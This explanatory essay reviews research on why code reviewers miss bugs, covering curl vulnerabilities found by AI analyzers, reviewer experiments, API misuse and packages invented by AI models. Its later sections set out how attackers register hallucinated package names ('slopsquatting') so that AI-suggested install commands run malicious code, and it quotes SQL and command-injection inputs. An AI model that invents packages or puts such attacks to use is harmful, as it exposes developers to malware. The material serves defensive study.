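If the other side sends a message of the wrong length, the function returns early and never releases the memory. An attacker who repeats this can make the program use more and more memory. A reviewer has to know that `gss_unwrap` allocates memory that the caller must release, but the release call a few lines down is a strong hint. The remaining steps are so few that they are unlikely to have overloaded anyone's working memory. More likely, nobody considered what happens to the memory when the function returns early. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the leak unless one sent a message of the wrong length.

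The telnet code had a different kind of flaw. In telnet, an old protocol for remote terminals, a byte with the value 255 marks the start of a command. A program sending option data that contains this byte has to write it twice so that the receiver doesn't mistake it for a command. curl copied user-supplied values, such as the terminal type, into the option data without doubling the byte. A reviewer could follow every line of the copying correctly and see nothing wrong, because the rule is in the telnet specification. Stenberg doesn't say how old this flaw was, but such an error can go unnoticed however many people read the code carefully, if none of them knows the rule.

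AISLE (2026) described the oldest vulnerability yet reported in curl, which had first shipped in March 2001, over 25 years earlier. To save time, curl's library keeps connections open and reuses them. If a program identified itself to a server with a client certificate and then switched to another certificate or private key, the library could keep using the old connection and send the next request under the wrong identity. The flaw is a delocalized defect, since one piece of code changes the certificate and another picks the connection. To find it, a reviewer has to know that the certificate proves identity for the whole connection and not for each request, and then check whether changing the certificate prevents reuse.

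The age of a defect is weak evidence of how many people missed it, because few may have read the code closely. Stenberg thinks a main reason the first AI tool found so much in curl is that it examined code hardly any other analyzer had covered. Conventional analyzers need a working build, and curl has too many possible builds to check them all. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that when Anthropic's Mythos model analyzed curl in May 2026, it found no problems in the most heavily used parts.

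In the same post, Stenberg lists four advantages of AI analyzers: they can apply knowledge of outside libraries' APIs, apply knowledge of network protocols, detect when code doesn't do what its comment describes, and check configurations that the project can't otherwise analyze. The first two depend on knowledge, and the others have more to do with comparison and thorough coverage. Stenberg also observes that the tools have found only new instances of familiar kinds of error. curl's developers therefore didn't need new concepts to understand these bugs, although they may well have needed a particular fact.

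Many of the missed errors would have done little harm. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg adds that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into, so a raw count exaggerates the harm done by reviewers' misses.

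A count of errors can also be too low, because one AI tool may miss what another finds. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security was finding anything more in curl. Stanislav Fort (2026), a researcher at AISLE, reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE found six more vulnerabilities within days.

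## How many misses happen because the reviewer was not looking?

The memory leak in curl's Kerberos code probably went unnoticed for a decade because nobody asked what happens when the function returns early. It's too late to ask the people who read that code, but an experimenter can tell reviewers who have just missed a flaw that there is something to find, and count how many then find it.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, did this with 146 volunteers, 105 of whom had programmed professionally for at least three years. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java from a program that manages employees' vacations. By random assignment, 80 of them got a version with an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker rewrite a database query:

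```java
String query =
  "SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'";
```

The program pastes the ID straight into the query. If somebody enters `' or '1'='1` as their ID, the condition becomes "the ID is empty, or 1 equals 1", which is true of every employee. Textbooks use this attack as a standard example. The other 66 reviewers got a flaw with no famous attack attached to it, in the line that works out the price of extra vacation days:

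```java
return numOfDaysToBuy * getVacationPriceMultiplier(employeeLevel) * 10;
```

Nothing stops the number of days from being negative. If the multiplier is 2, an employee who "buys" −5 days pays −100, so the company owes them money.

The experiment then ran as follows:

1. Participants reviewed the code. They knew the study was about code review, but not that it was about security.
2. They learned that security was the subject, read a definition of a vulnerability, and answered questions about their own security knowledge and habits.
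3. The experimenters warned them that the code they had just reviewed contained a vulnerability, without giving its type or location.
4. Participants reviewed the code again, unless they thought they had already found the vulnerability.
5. The experimenters showed them the flaw and asked why they had found or missed it.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found at once | Found after the warning | Never found |
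|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Negative quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |
| Both | 146 | 66 (45%) | 20 (14%) | 60 (41%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts. Its text gives 18% for the 14 reviewers who found the negative quantity at once, but 14 of 66 is 21%.

Of the 80 reviewers who missed their flaw at first, 20 (25%) found it after the warning. They included 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection (46%), but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative quantity (13%). With a different mix of flaws, the share of misses attributed to inattention could have been an eighth or nearly half.

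Even for these two flaws, the shares are rough. They may be too high, because no group reread the code without a warning, and some people find more on a second reading anyway. Three reviewers had also suspected the SQL injection the first time but lacked confidence until they got the warning. The shares may instead be too low, because the warning was vague and a more specific one might have helped more people find the flaws.

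Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the misses. Both versions of the code also contained an ordinary bug at a boundary value. The 76 participants who found that bug were not significantly more likely than the others to find the vulnerability.

### What did the other 60 lack?

Among the 15 participants who never found the SQL injection, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience, mentioned seven times. One participant had not known that such code was a vulnerability. These misses seem to come from missing knowledge.

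The 45 reviewers who never found the negative quantity are harder to classify. Ten blamed a lack of attention, nine a focus on other aspects of the code, and six a lack of knowledge or experience. Eight had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The second review was optional for anyone who thought they had already succeeded, so some of those eight may never have looked again. The reviewers gave all these explanations after the experimenters had revealed the answer, when a flaw tends to look obvious.

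Every programmer knows that an integer can be negative, and following a negative number through one multiplication takes a few seconds. Yet telling reviewers to look for a vulnerability helped hardly any of them find this one. Most of them seem not to have considered that somebody might enter a number no honest customer would.

This idea doesn't fit easily into a scheme of knowledge, tracing and attention. It isn't a fact about the code, like the behaviour of `abspath`, and a reviewer can agree that attackers enter strange values without thinking to try one here. If reviewers were told to "see what happens if the number of days is negative", they would probably catch nearly all the errors they had missed, which would make these attention misses by definition. But that instruction tells reviewers the answer. An experimenter could give many hints that are less specific than this but more specific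 than the bare warning, such as "check the inputs", and whether a miss counts as an attention miss depends on which hint is chosen. Braz and colleagues tried only the bare warning, the vaguest of these.

The reviewers who found the negative quantity at once mostly credited a habit, such as always checking what users can enter. Those who found the SQL injection more often said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had come across it before. One wrote that "whenever I see an SQL statement, I consider the possibility of injection". Reviewers who know a famous attack therefore know both where to look and what is wrong, and can catch the flaw without having set out to search for it.

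### Asking for a security review from the start

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison group in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Less is More*. They gave 150 developers 160 lines of Java for registering users of a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities. When a database query failed, it wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers have long been able to break.

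One group simply reviewed the code. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the second group's instructions and a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions from a widely used guide by the security foundation OWASP, and the shorter had seven, all relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
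|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper describes developers with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding the flaw divided by the chance of missing it). The chance of finding the flaw rose about threefold for MD5 and about fifteenfold for the log. Only one reviewer without the instructions found the log flaw, and that reviewer worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this kind of logging.

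The table also gives an estimate of how many misses happened because reviewers weren't looking. Without the instruction, 79% of reviewers missed the use of MD5, compared with 39% of those who had it. If the instruction didn't cause anyone to miss a flaw they would otherwise have caught, it prevented 40 of every 79 misses, or about half. The same calculation for the log gives 45%. The groups were so small that the true shares could easily be a third or two thirds, but both estimates are close to the 46% for SQL injection in the earlier experiment.

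Ordinary reviewers may resemble the group without instructions. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites an analysis by Yu and colleagues of 430,000 review comments from open-source communities, in which less than 1% of the discussions were about security defects. This could be because reviewers rarely look for such defects or because the code rarely contains them.

Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the security instruction. A checklist mostly supplies questions, so we can't conclude from this that knowledge doesn't help. One participant with a checklist considered the choice of MD5 during the review and judged it a good one, not knowing how weak it was. This was a knowledge miss, because the reviewer had looked in the right place. Participants who had the security instruction but no checklist also gave lack of knowledge as their main reason for missing MD5. To test the effect of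 knowledge directly, an experimenter would have to tell some reviewers that MD5 is broken.

Both experiments scored reviewers only on the planted flaws and not on false alarms, so the results don't show what the extra catches cost.

### Comments from an earlier reviewer

Reviewers on real projects rarely get a warning from an experimenter, but they often see a colleague's comments. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether such comments affect what reviewers notice. They asked 85 developers to find as many bugs as possible in one of two pieces of Java code. Each piece had three planted bugs, two of the same type, and some participants saw a comment that pointed out one of those two.

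In one piece of code, the comment pointed out a parameter that could be null (hold no value), which would crash the program. Reviewers rarely check for this because they expect the calling code to prevent it. Of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment, 13 (62%) found the other null bug, compared with 2 of the 17 (12%) who didn't see it. In the other piece, the comment pointed out a mishandled boundary value, which reviewers usually check for anyway. The matching bug was found by 10 of the 22 reviewers (45%) who saw that comment and 8 of the 25 (32%) who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

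All the participants were already looking for bugs, so a general intention to find errors doesn't lead people to notice every kind. But the comment may have provided information as well as directing attention. Some participants who missed a null bug said they hadn't considered that a Java `Integer` can be null, which the comment would have told them.

Looking for one type of bug could make reviewers miss others. Reviewers who saw the null comment found the unrelated bug 67% of the time, compared with 82% for those who didn't. In the other piece of code, the rates were 59% and 64%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but groups of about 20 people are too small to rule out a real drop.

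### The last file in the list

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers may be tired or hurried by the time they reach the end. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, gave 106 participants a change of five short files and swapped the first and last for about half of them. One of those two files contained this bug:

```java
// Customers at level 2 to 4 receive a 10% discount.
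if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) {
    discountRate = 0.1;
}
```

A customer at level 2 wrongly gets no discount, because the condition should be "2 or more". Anyone who compares the comment with the condition can see this. When the file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, and when it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. The share who missed it rose from 39% to 64%, so roughly two fifths of the misses when the file came last would not have happened if it had come first.

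The other file lacked a `break` statement, so the program also applied a second shipping charge. Participants found this bug 52% of the time when the file came first and 43% when it came last, which is not a significant difference. A missing `break` may stand out even to a tired reader because the neighbouring cases all have one, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

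Reviewers may have missed the discount bug because their attention faded or because their working memory was overloaded. Fading attention is the more likely cause, because the first and last files were unrelated and reviewers had little need to carry details between them. Reviewers also had the first file on screen for longer, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last.

Most participants (73%) said that position had not affected their chance of finding the discount bug. Fregnan and colleagues think this belief doesn't match the results. But a difference of 25 percentage points could arise if position decided the outcome for only a quarter of reviewers, and most of the participants who saw no effect would then be right about themselves.

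### What project histories can add

The effect looks much smaller in the records of real projects. Rahman and colleagues studied 330,343 pull requests and inferred latent bugs from later fixes. They found these bugs in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and latent bugs was only 0.022.

Even this small difference may have nothing to do with position. The rate of latent bugs also varied with the size of the pull request, from over 60% with two or three files to 35.1% with ten and over 59% with more than twenty. The figure for first position includes the safer medium-sized pull requests, but the figure for thirtieth position covers only pull requests with at least thirty files, so size alone might produce the gap. Because files are listed alphabetically, position also depends on a file's name, which often reflects what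 the file does. Rahman and colleagues did not adjust for how complex each file was or how often it changed.

Reviewers don't always read files in the order they are listed. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* and found that only 42.4% follow the list's alphabetical order. Many of the others start with the most important files or group related ones. If a reviewer reads the thirtieth file first, fatigue from reading the files listed above it can't explain an error missed there.

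Pull request size is more clearly connected with visible attention. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a fifteen-file pull request are about 40% of those for a file in a five-file pull request. A reviewer may have read a file carefully and left no comment because nothing was wrong, so the drop doesn't measure misses.

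Comments are a poor guide to misses in another way. After adjustment for pull request size, files with latent bugs had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than files without them. This is more likely because reviewers comment more on difficult files, where bugs are also easiest to miss, than because attention makes reviewers miss bugs.

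## Which bugs are missed because the reviewer does not know the library or the security rule?

Reviewers who had been told only to focus on security said they missed the use of MD5 mainly because they lacked knowledge. Nothing in the code shows that MD5 is weak. Many library functions have rules for their use that appear in the documentation but not in the code that calls the function. Programmers call breaking such a rule *API misuse*. The faulty code usually compiles and often passes its tests.

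Units are a simple case. In Python, `time.sleep(30)` waits for 30 seconds, while in JavaScript `setTimeout(retry, 30)` waits for 30 milliseconds. Thread safety is harder to notice. Java's `SimpleDateFormat` formats dates correctly until two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) share one formatter, and then it can produce wrong dates. Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *API Blindspots*, list more such rules from Java's standard library, including these:

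| Kind of rule | What the code does | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | Encrypts data piece by piece and stores the output | Without a last call to `Cipher.doFinal()`, the end of the data is missing |
| Releasing a resource | Encrypts a file through a `CipherOutputStream` and never closes it | Nobody can decrypt the result back into the original |
| Return value | Reads the size of a file in a zip archive with `ZipEntry.getSize()` | The function returns −1 if the size is unknown, and an attacker can forge the size |
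| Conditions | Marks a secret temporary file for deletion with `deleteOnExit()` | Java deletes the file only on a normal shutdown, so it survives a crash |

### A certificate for the wrong server

The fault can also lie in something a function doesn't do unless the programmer asks for it. In an earlier experiment, Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014), in *It's the Psychology Stupid*, showed developers a Python program that connects to a server. These are its central lines:

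```python
sock = socket.socket()
sock.connect((HOSTNAME, PORTNUMBER))
ssl_sock = ssl.wrap_socket(
    sock,
    cert_reqs=ssl.CERT_REQUIRED,
    ca_certs="/etc/ssl/certs/ca-certificates.crt")
```

Suppose the program opens a connection to the server bank.example and then switches on SSL, a protocol that encrypts the traffic. Encryption doesn't help if an impostor is at the other end, so the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular name. The program should check that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and that the name on it is bank.example.

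`wrap_socket` made only the first check, though the last two lines seem to cover both by requiring a certificate and supplying a list of trusted authorities. The programmer had to call another function, `match_hostname`, to make the second. Without that call, someone who controlled the network and owned attacker.example could get a genuine certificate for that name, present it to the program, and pass for the bank. Python removed `wrap_socket` in version 3.12.

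Oliveira and colleagues instead explain the flaw by saying that `wrap_socket` doesn't validate certificates at all. That is true by default, but their code overrides the default with `CERT_REQUIRED`.

The one clue in the code is that `HOSTNAME` goes into `connect` but never into `wrap_socket`, so `wrap_socket` has no name to check against the certificate. A reader will recognize this as a clue only if they know that a program has to check the name. A reader who knows that general rule about certificates can look up how this particular Python function behaves.

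On a scale from 0 to 2, participants averaged 0.37 on this flaw, the lowest of the six tested, and 1.27 on SQL injection, the highest.

Of the 47 participants, most of whom were developers from industry, 25 (53%) knew about a flaw but failed to connect it with the code. For 17 of the 25, this happened with a login page that gives different messages for an unknown user name and a wrong password, which lets an attacker find out which names exist. These misses look more like lapses of attention than missing knowledge. However, participants reported what they knew only after finishing the tasks, and recognizing the name of a flaw takes less knowledge than recognizing the flaw in code. Participants who were familiar with more of the flaws also scored higher (a correlation of 0.4).

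### Puzzles with and without a trap

The 2018 study measured how much worse readers do when they don't know a rule. Oliveira and colleagues use the word *blindspot* for a misconception or oversight about an API function that leads a developer to break the function's rules. They gave 109 Java developers, 70 of them professionals, six puzzles each. Each puzzle was a short program with a multiple-choice question about its behaviour, and four contained a function known to cause blindspots. Participants did not know that the study was about security.

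In one puzzle, a function called `setDate` takes a date as text and passes it to the Windows command line. If the text is `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s`, the server changes its date and then shuts down. Participants had to choose among five statements, and the correct one was that `setDate` might do more than change the date.

In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 129 Python developers and new puzzles. The Python developers solved 74% of the puzzles without a trap and 36% of those with one. The Java developers in the earlier experiment had solved 46% and 29%.

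The traps caused only some of the failures on the trap puzzles. The Java developers also failed 54% of the puzzles without traps. If the two kinds of puzzle were otherwise equally hard, the traps account for 17 of every 71 failures on the trap puzzles in Java, about a quarter, and 38 of every 64 in Python, about three fifths. These shares are rough because the puzzles used different code.

In a third study, *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) gave eight Python puzzles to 37 freelance programmers. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. The odds of a correct answer were 0.28 times as high on puzzles with a trap as on puzzles without one. This is a weaker effect than the one Brun and colleagues found, an odds ratio of 0.17, although Ivory and colleagues describe it as larger.

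The new result also depends on only two trap-free puzzles, the same two for every participant, so it would be too large if those two happened to be easy. Ivory and colleagues suspect that some participants used ChatGPT on a separate reasoning test, because 78% of participants got a perfect score, compared with 17% in the original study of that test. If they also used it on the puzzles, the results partly measure ChatGPT's knowledge in late 2023.

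None of the three puzzle studies found that years of programming, technical proficiency or skill in the language predicted how many trap puzzles a developer solved. In the study by Ivory and colleagues, security knowledge didn't predict it either, but that study had only 37 participants and could easily have missed a modest benefit from any of these. The two larger studies are more convincing, but they measured experience in general. A developer who has written Java for twenty years without encrypting anything may know no more about `Cipher.doFinal()` than a student. To find out whether knowledge helps, the researchers would have had to ask participants about the particular rule, or tell it to half of them.

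Brun and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't show why developers fail on the traps. Inattention probably isn't the whole explanation, because the answer options mentioned the right behaviour. Anyone who read the `setDate` question had to consider whether the function might do more than change the date. They could still reject that option because they didn't think of an input that would trigger the behaviour, as with the negative number of vacation days.

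Failed tracing is also unlikely to explain most of the effect, because the puzzles were short and developers' working-memory span made no difference to the results in Python. Developers with better long-term recall solved more of the trap puzzles, as we would expect if the task depends on remembering a fact about a function. But this was the only significant result among seven cognitive tests and may be a coincidence.

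### Code that an AI wrote and a developer accepted

A developer who writes a function call by hand has usually read something about the function first. When an AI model writes the call, the developer may first see the function in the finished code, and has to judge the call as a reviewer would.

Perry and colleagues asked participants to write a function that signs a message with a given key. Only 3% of those with an AI assistant solved the task securely, compared with 21% of those without. The most common error in the first group was an unsafe source of random numbers, which came from the library the assistant had picked. The assistant often chose libraries described as insecure in their own documentation. One participant noticed that the assistant's code lacked an import statement, added the library, wrote tests, and submitted the function once it passed. The tests could show that the function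 produced signatures, but not that an attacker couldn't forge them.

These participants knew the tasks were about security and could search the web, so a general warning and access to the documentation were not enough for most of them.

The assistant also made SQL injection vulnerabilities more common. On a database task, 36% of participants with the assistant wrote vulnerable code, compared with 7% of those without it. Participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's answers to this task into their own code, while those with it copied 7%. Across all the tasks, after adjustment for background, working without the assistant and having taken a security class each nearly doubled the odds of a secure solution. One estimate is just above the usual threshold for statistical significance and the other just below, but they suggest that specific teaching can help where general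 experience doesn't.

Perry and colleagues describe another early experiment, *Lost at C* by Sandoval and colleagues, as inconclusive about whether an assistant makes code less secure. They note that it used a weaker model and covered only functions in C. Their own C task also gave mixed results. Participants never copied the assistant's output directly in that task, partly because the assistant kept answering in other languages, so it had fewer chances to make their code less secure. Both experiments used versions of OpenAI's Codex from the early 2020s, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models. The experiments are still useful evidence of how people treat code they didn't write.

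Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched public commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits whose messages attributed a problem to an AI tool, and confirmed 230 of them. In 24 cases, the AI had called the wrong function or passed the wrong parameters to the right one. These functions all exist, unlike the invented packages that AI models sometimes recommend.

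Such a commit proves that faulty code got into a project, but it rarely shows that anybody read the code first, and a bug counts as missed here only if somebody did. One exception is a commit with the message "Fix bugs introduced by Copilot (and my poor review skills)". Copilot had written a call to `selectRelevantChunks()`. The developer noticed something wrong with the call, took it for a type problem, and later found that the code should have called `selectChunks()` instead. The developer had looked at the right line and suspected a problem, so they probably missed the bug because they didn't know what the two functions do.

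In another project, Copilot updated a script to use a newer version of the encryption library OpenSSL. The script verifies the download with a checksum, a long string of letters and digits, and Copilot replaced the checksum with an invented one. A reviewer can't tell that a checksum is wrong just by reading it and has to compare it with the published value. The harm was small this time because the script would have rejected the download.

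Running the code can expose a misuse even if the developer doesn't know the rule. Tufano and colleagues also studied conversations in which developers had reported problems to ChatGPT. In one, the model had written `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key. The number 20 stands for Caps Lock in one common numbering of keys, but for the letter T in this library. A user who presses both keys will find the mistake without knowing either numbering. Ordinary use won't expose the missing name check in the certificate example, because the program works normally until somebody attacks it.

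Nobody can calculate from these commits how often reviewers miss API misuse, because they include only problems that somebody found, fixed and publicly blamed on an AI. If nobody on a project knows the fact needed to spot a flaw, the flaw stays in the code and no commit records it.

### What reviewers say they lack

Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten professional developers and surveyed 182 code reviewers for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*. They asked what makes it hard to ensure security during a review. The most common answer, given by 44 respondents, was too little security knowledge or training. Nine mentioned a lack of knowledge about their own codebase, eight mentioned the use of third-party libraries, and six mentioned a lack of time.

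Third-party libraries are hard to check partly because their code is not in the change under review. One respondent noted that a library may contain a vulnerability that isn't visible from the outside. Few teams can rely on security experts to find such problems, since only 12% of respondents said that these experts review their changes.

The low number for libraries may understate how many misses come from not knowing them, because people can report only the gaps they are aware of. A reviewer who has never heard that `wrap_socket` skips the hostname check won't report that gap, and may think they know the library well.

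AI assistance could widen such gaps. Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 software developers learn to use an unfamiliar library and randomly chose who could use AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the developers with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they did not finish the learning task significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, although they may have differed from the others in other ways.

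The test measured what the developers remembered, whereas a reviewer can consult the manual. But if developers learn less about a library while building with it, they bring less knowledge to the next review of code that uses it. They may also be less able to answer a reviewer's questions about their own changes. Both points are inferences, because Shen and Tamkin did not test code review.

### Can a reviewer just look it up?

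Missing knowledge still matters even though a search engine or an AI model can supply almost any fact about a library in seconds, because the reviewer has to decide what to look up. Suppose a file contains 25 calls to library functions and it takes two minutes to check the documentation for each. Checking them all would take 50 minutes, several times as long as participants in the file-order experiment spent on the first file. Reviewers therefore have to choose which calls to check, and they will naturally choose the ones that seem doubtful.

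People don't seem to doubt functions with traps more than other functions. After each puzzle, participants in the two larger studies rated its difficulty and clarity, their familiarity with its functions, and their confidence in their answer. The ratings were about the same whether or not the puzzle had a trap. Brun and colleagues told their Python developers that they could use outside resources, but the developers still got only 36% of the trap puzzles right. They could also have run the code, but none reported doing so.

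Confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is correct. Ivory and colleagues found that each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale raised the odds of a correct answer by 23%, but the effect was no longer significant in a second analysis that included the other ratings. Even if the effect is real, it is too weak for a reviewer to use in choosing which of 25 calls to check.

Reviewers who know that they lack knowledge can ask for help. One developer whom Braz and Bacchelli interviewed, who was not a security specialist, sometimes felt unsure about a piece of code and then suggested that the security team review it. Another admitted to overlooking small things, sometimes without knowing that an attacker could exploit them. In those cases, a search engine could not help because the developer did not know there was anything to look up.

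People sometimes find rules they did not already suspect. Some participants who solved the file-path task in Perry and colleagues' study had learned online about canonicalizing paths. They needed a reason to read about file paths, but they didn't have to know beforehand that symbolic links were a danger. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants with the AI assistant may have searched the web less, and so had fewer chances to make such discoveries. A reviewer of finished code has even fewer chances, because someone who doesn't have to write the function has less reason to read about how to write it.

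General knowledge can also lead a reviewer to doubt code. Someone who knows that programs must check the name on a certificate can ask where this program does it, even if they have never used Python's `ssl` module. The rule applies to every language and library that makes secure connections, so it is more useful to a reviewer than the details of any one function. This may also be why a security class seems to help even though years of programming don't.

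For the same reason, the cause of a miss can depend on whether the reviewer has the documentation. Suppose a reviewer approves the certificate code, and we then ask, "Does anything here check the name on the certificate?" With the manual, the reviewer looks up `wrap_socket` and finds the flaw, so the miss counts as one of attention. Without it, the same reviewer can't tell whether `wrap_socket` checks the name and has to be told that it doesn't, so the miss counts as one of knowledge.

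## Why do developers accept packages that do not exist?

A package is a bundle of code that programmers can install and use in their own programs. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. AI models sometimes recommend a package that nobody has published. A developer who accepts one seems to lack a single fact, which one search of the registry would provide. But the search stops helping once somebody publishes a package under the invented name. Sometimes an AI agent also installs the package without any person reading the name.

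### How can an invented name work?

A language model writes package names as it writes other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Unless it can search the registry, it can't check that a package exists. Charlie Eriksen gives a JavaScript example in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. A model apparently blended the names of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, into `react-codeshift`, which didn't exist.

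A model can also confuse two names for the same software. Models repeatedly told users to install `huggingface-cli`, a command-line tool from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, with `pip install huggingface-cli`. The tool is part of the `huggingface_hub` package, so the correct command was `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

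If nobody has registered the invented name, the install command fails and the developer finds out at once. But anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note which of the packages it names don't exist, and publish a harmful package under one of those names. The install command then works for the next developer who gets the same suggestion. The package can run its code during installation, before the developer uses it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack *slopsquatting*.

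### How often do models invent packages?

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Code often doesn't state which packages it needs, so they also asked each model to list them, and compared the answers with the package registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones.

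An attacker needs invented names that a model will repeat. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the repeated names by running the same prompt a few times.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same set of prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages in their responses did not exist. A developer who asked for 100 pieces of code would have received two or three that contained an invented package. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements and didn't ask the models to list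 packages.

All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model. Just over half of these names are one edit away from a registered package's name. If that package is well known, even a developer who uses it could overlook the difference.

Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended.

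These experiments tested models that answered from memory. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves, can check a name against the registry. *YUL* (2026), a study of outdated dependencies, found that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly used tools that look up the latest release when adding Python and JavaScript packages. The lookup fails if the package doesn't exist, but succeeds if an attacker has registered the name.

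Churilov tracked 2,282 invented names. Somebody registered 25 of them (about 1%) within roughly six months, so for the great majority the install command still only produces an error message. At least one of the 25 registered packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the names. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had once hosted malware and that the registries had since removed.

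### What does a search of the registry settle?

A developer may believe an invented package name and approve the code. As with the certificate code, this is an attention miss if the developer could have looked the name up when told to check it, and a knowledge miss otherwise.

Once an attacker registers the package's name, a developer told to check that the package exists will find it and approve the code again. To catch the error, the developer has to know that a registry entry proves very little and then investigate the package's *provenance*: who published it, how old it is, how many people use it and where its source code is. The same developer could therefore miss the same line from inattention before the name is registered and from missing knowledge afterwards.

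Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, describes how an engineer at the software company Softjourn caught a package name that a coding agent had invented and recommended. An attacker had already registered the name, so checking only that the package existed would not have exposed the problem. The company requires staff to check every package an AI recommends, so the engineer opened the source repository, saw that it was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and stopped.

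A package's age doesn't show that it is the right one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files and gets the suggestion `pip install tabula`. That package exists, but it formats text tables and has nothing to do with PDFs. The developer needs `tabula-py`.

| Package | In the registry? | Result of installing it | What the developer has to find out |
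|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, unregistered | No | An error message | Whether it exists |
| Invented, registered by an attacker | Yes, recently | The attacker's code runs | Who published it, and when |
| `tabula`, for PDF tables | Yes, with its last release in 2012 | An unrelated tool | What it does |
| `tabula-py`, for PDF tables | Yes | The right tool | That it is the right tool |

Download counts can also mislead, because each install makes an invented package look more established. For *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado published an empty package called `huggingface-cli` and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. A cautious developer who then looked it up would have seen a popular package.

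Models can also make false claims about where a package comes from. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a model described the nonexistent npm package `@secure-io/sanitize` as a Microsoft library, which gives the reader a reason not to check. Asking a model how to use a suspicious package doesn't show whether the package exists. When a request named `dotenv-vault-lite`, another nonexistent package, 16 of the paper's 17 models treated it as real. One of them provided an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

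Searching the registry can also raise false alarms, because Python code may import a package under a name that differs from its registry name. For example, `import yaml` imports the package PyYAML. Churilov's earlier list of names supposedly invented by all five models included 26 that came only from correct import statements.

### Did anybody read the name?

An invented package can get into a project in three ways, and only one of them is a knowledge miss:

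- A developer reads the name and believes it. This is a knowledge miss, at least if a search of the registry would not have exposed the package.
- A developer approves the code without reading the name. This is an attention miss if pointing to the name would have led the developer to check it and find the problem.
- An agent installs the package and nobody reads the name, so there is no miss.

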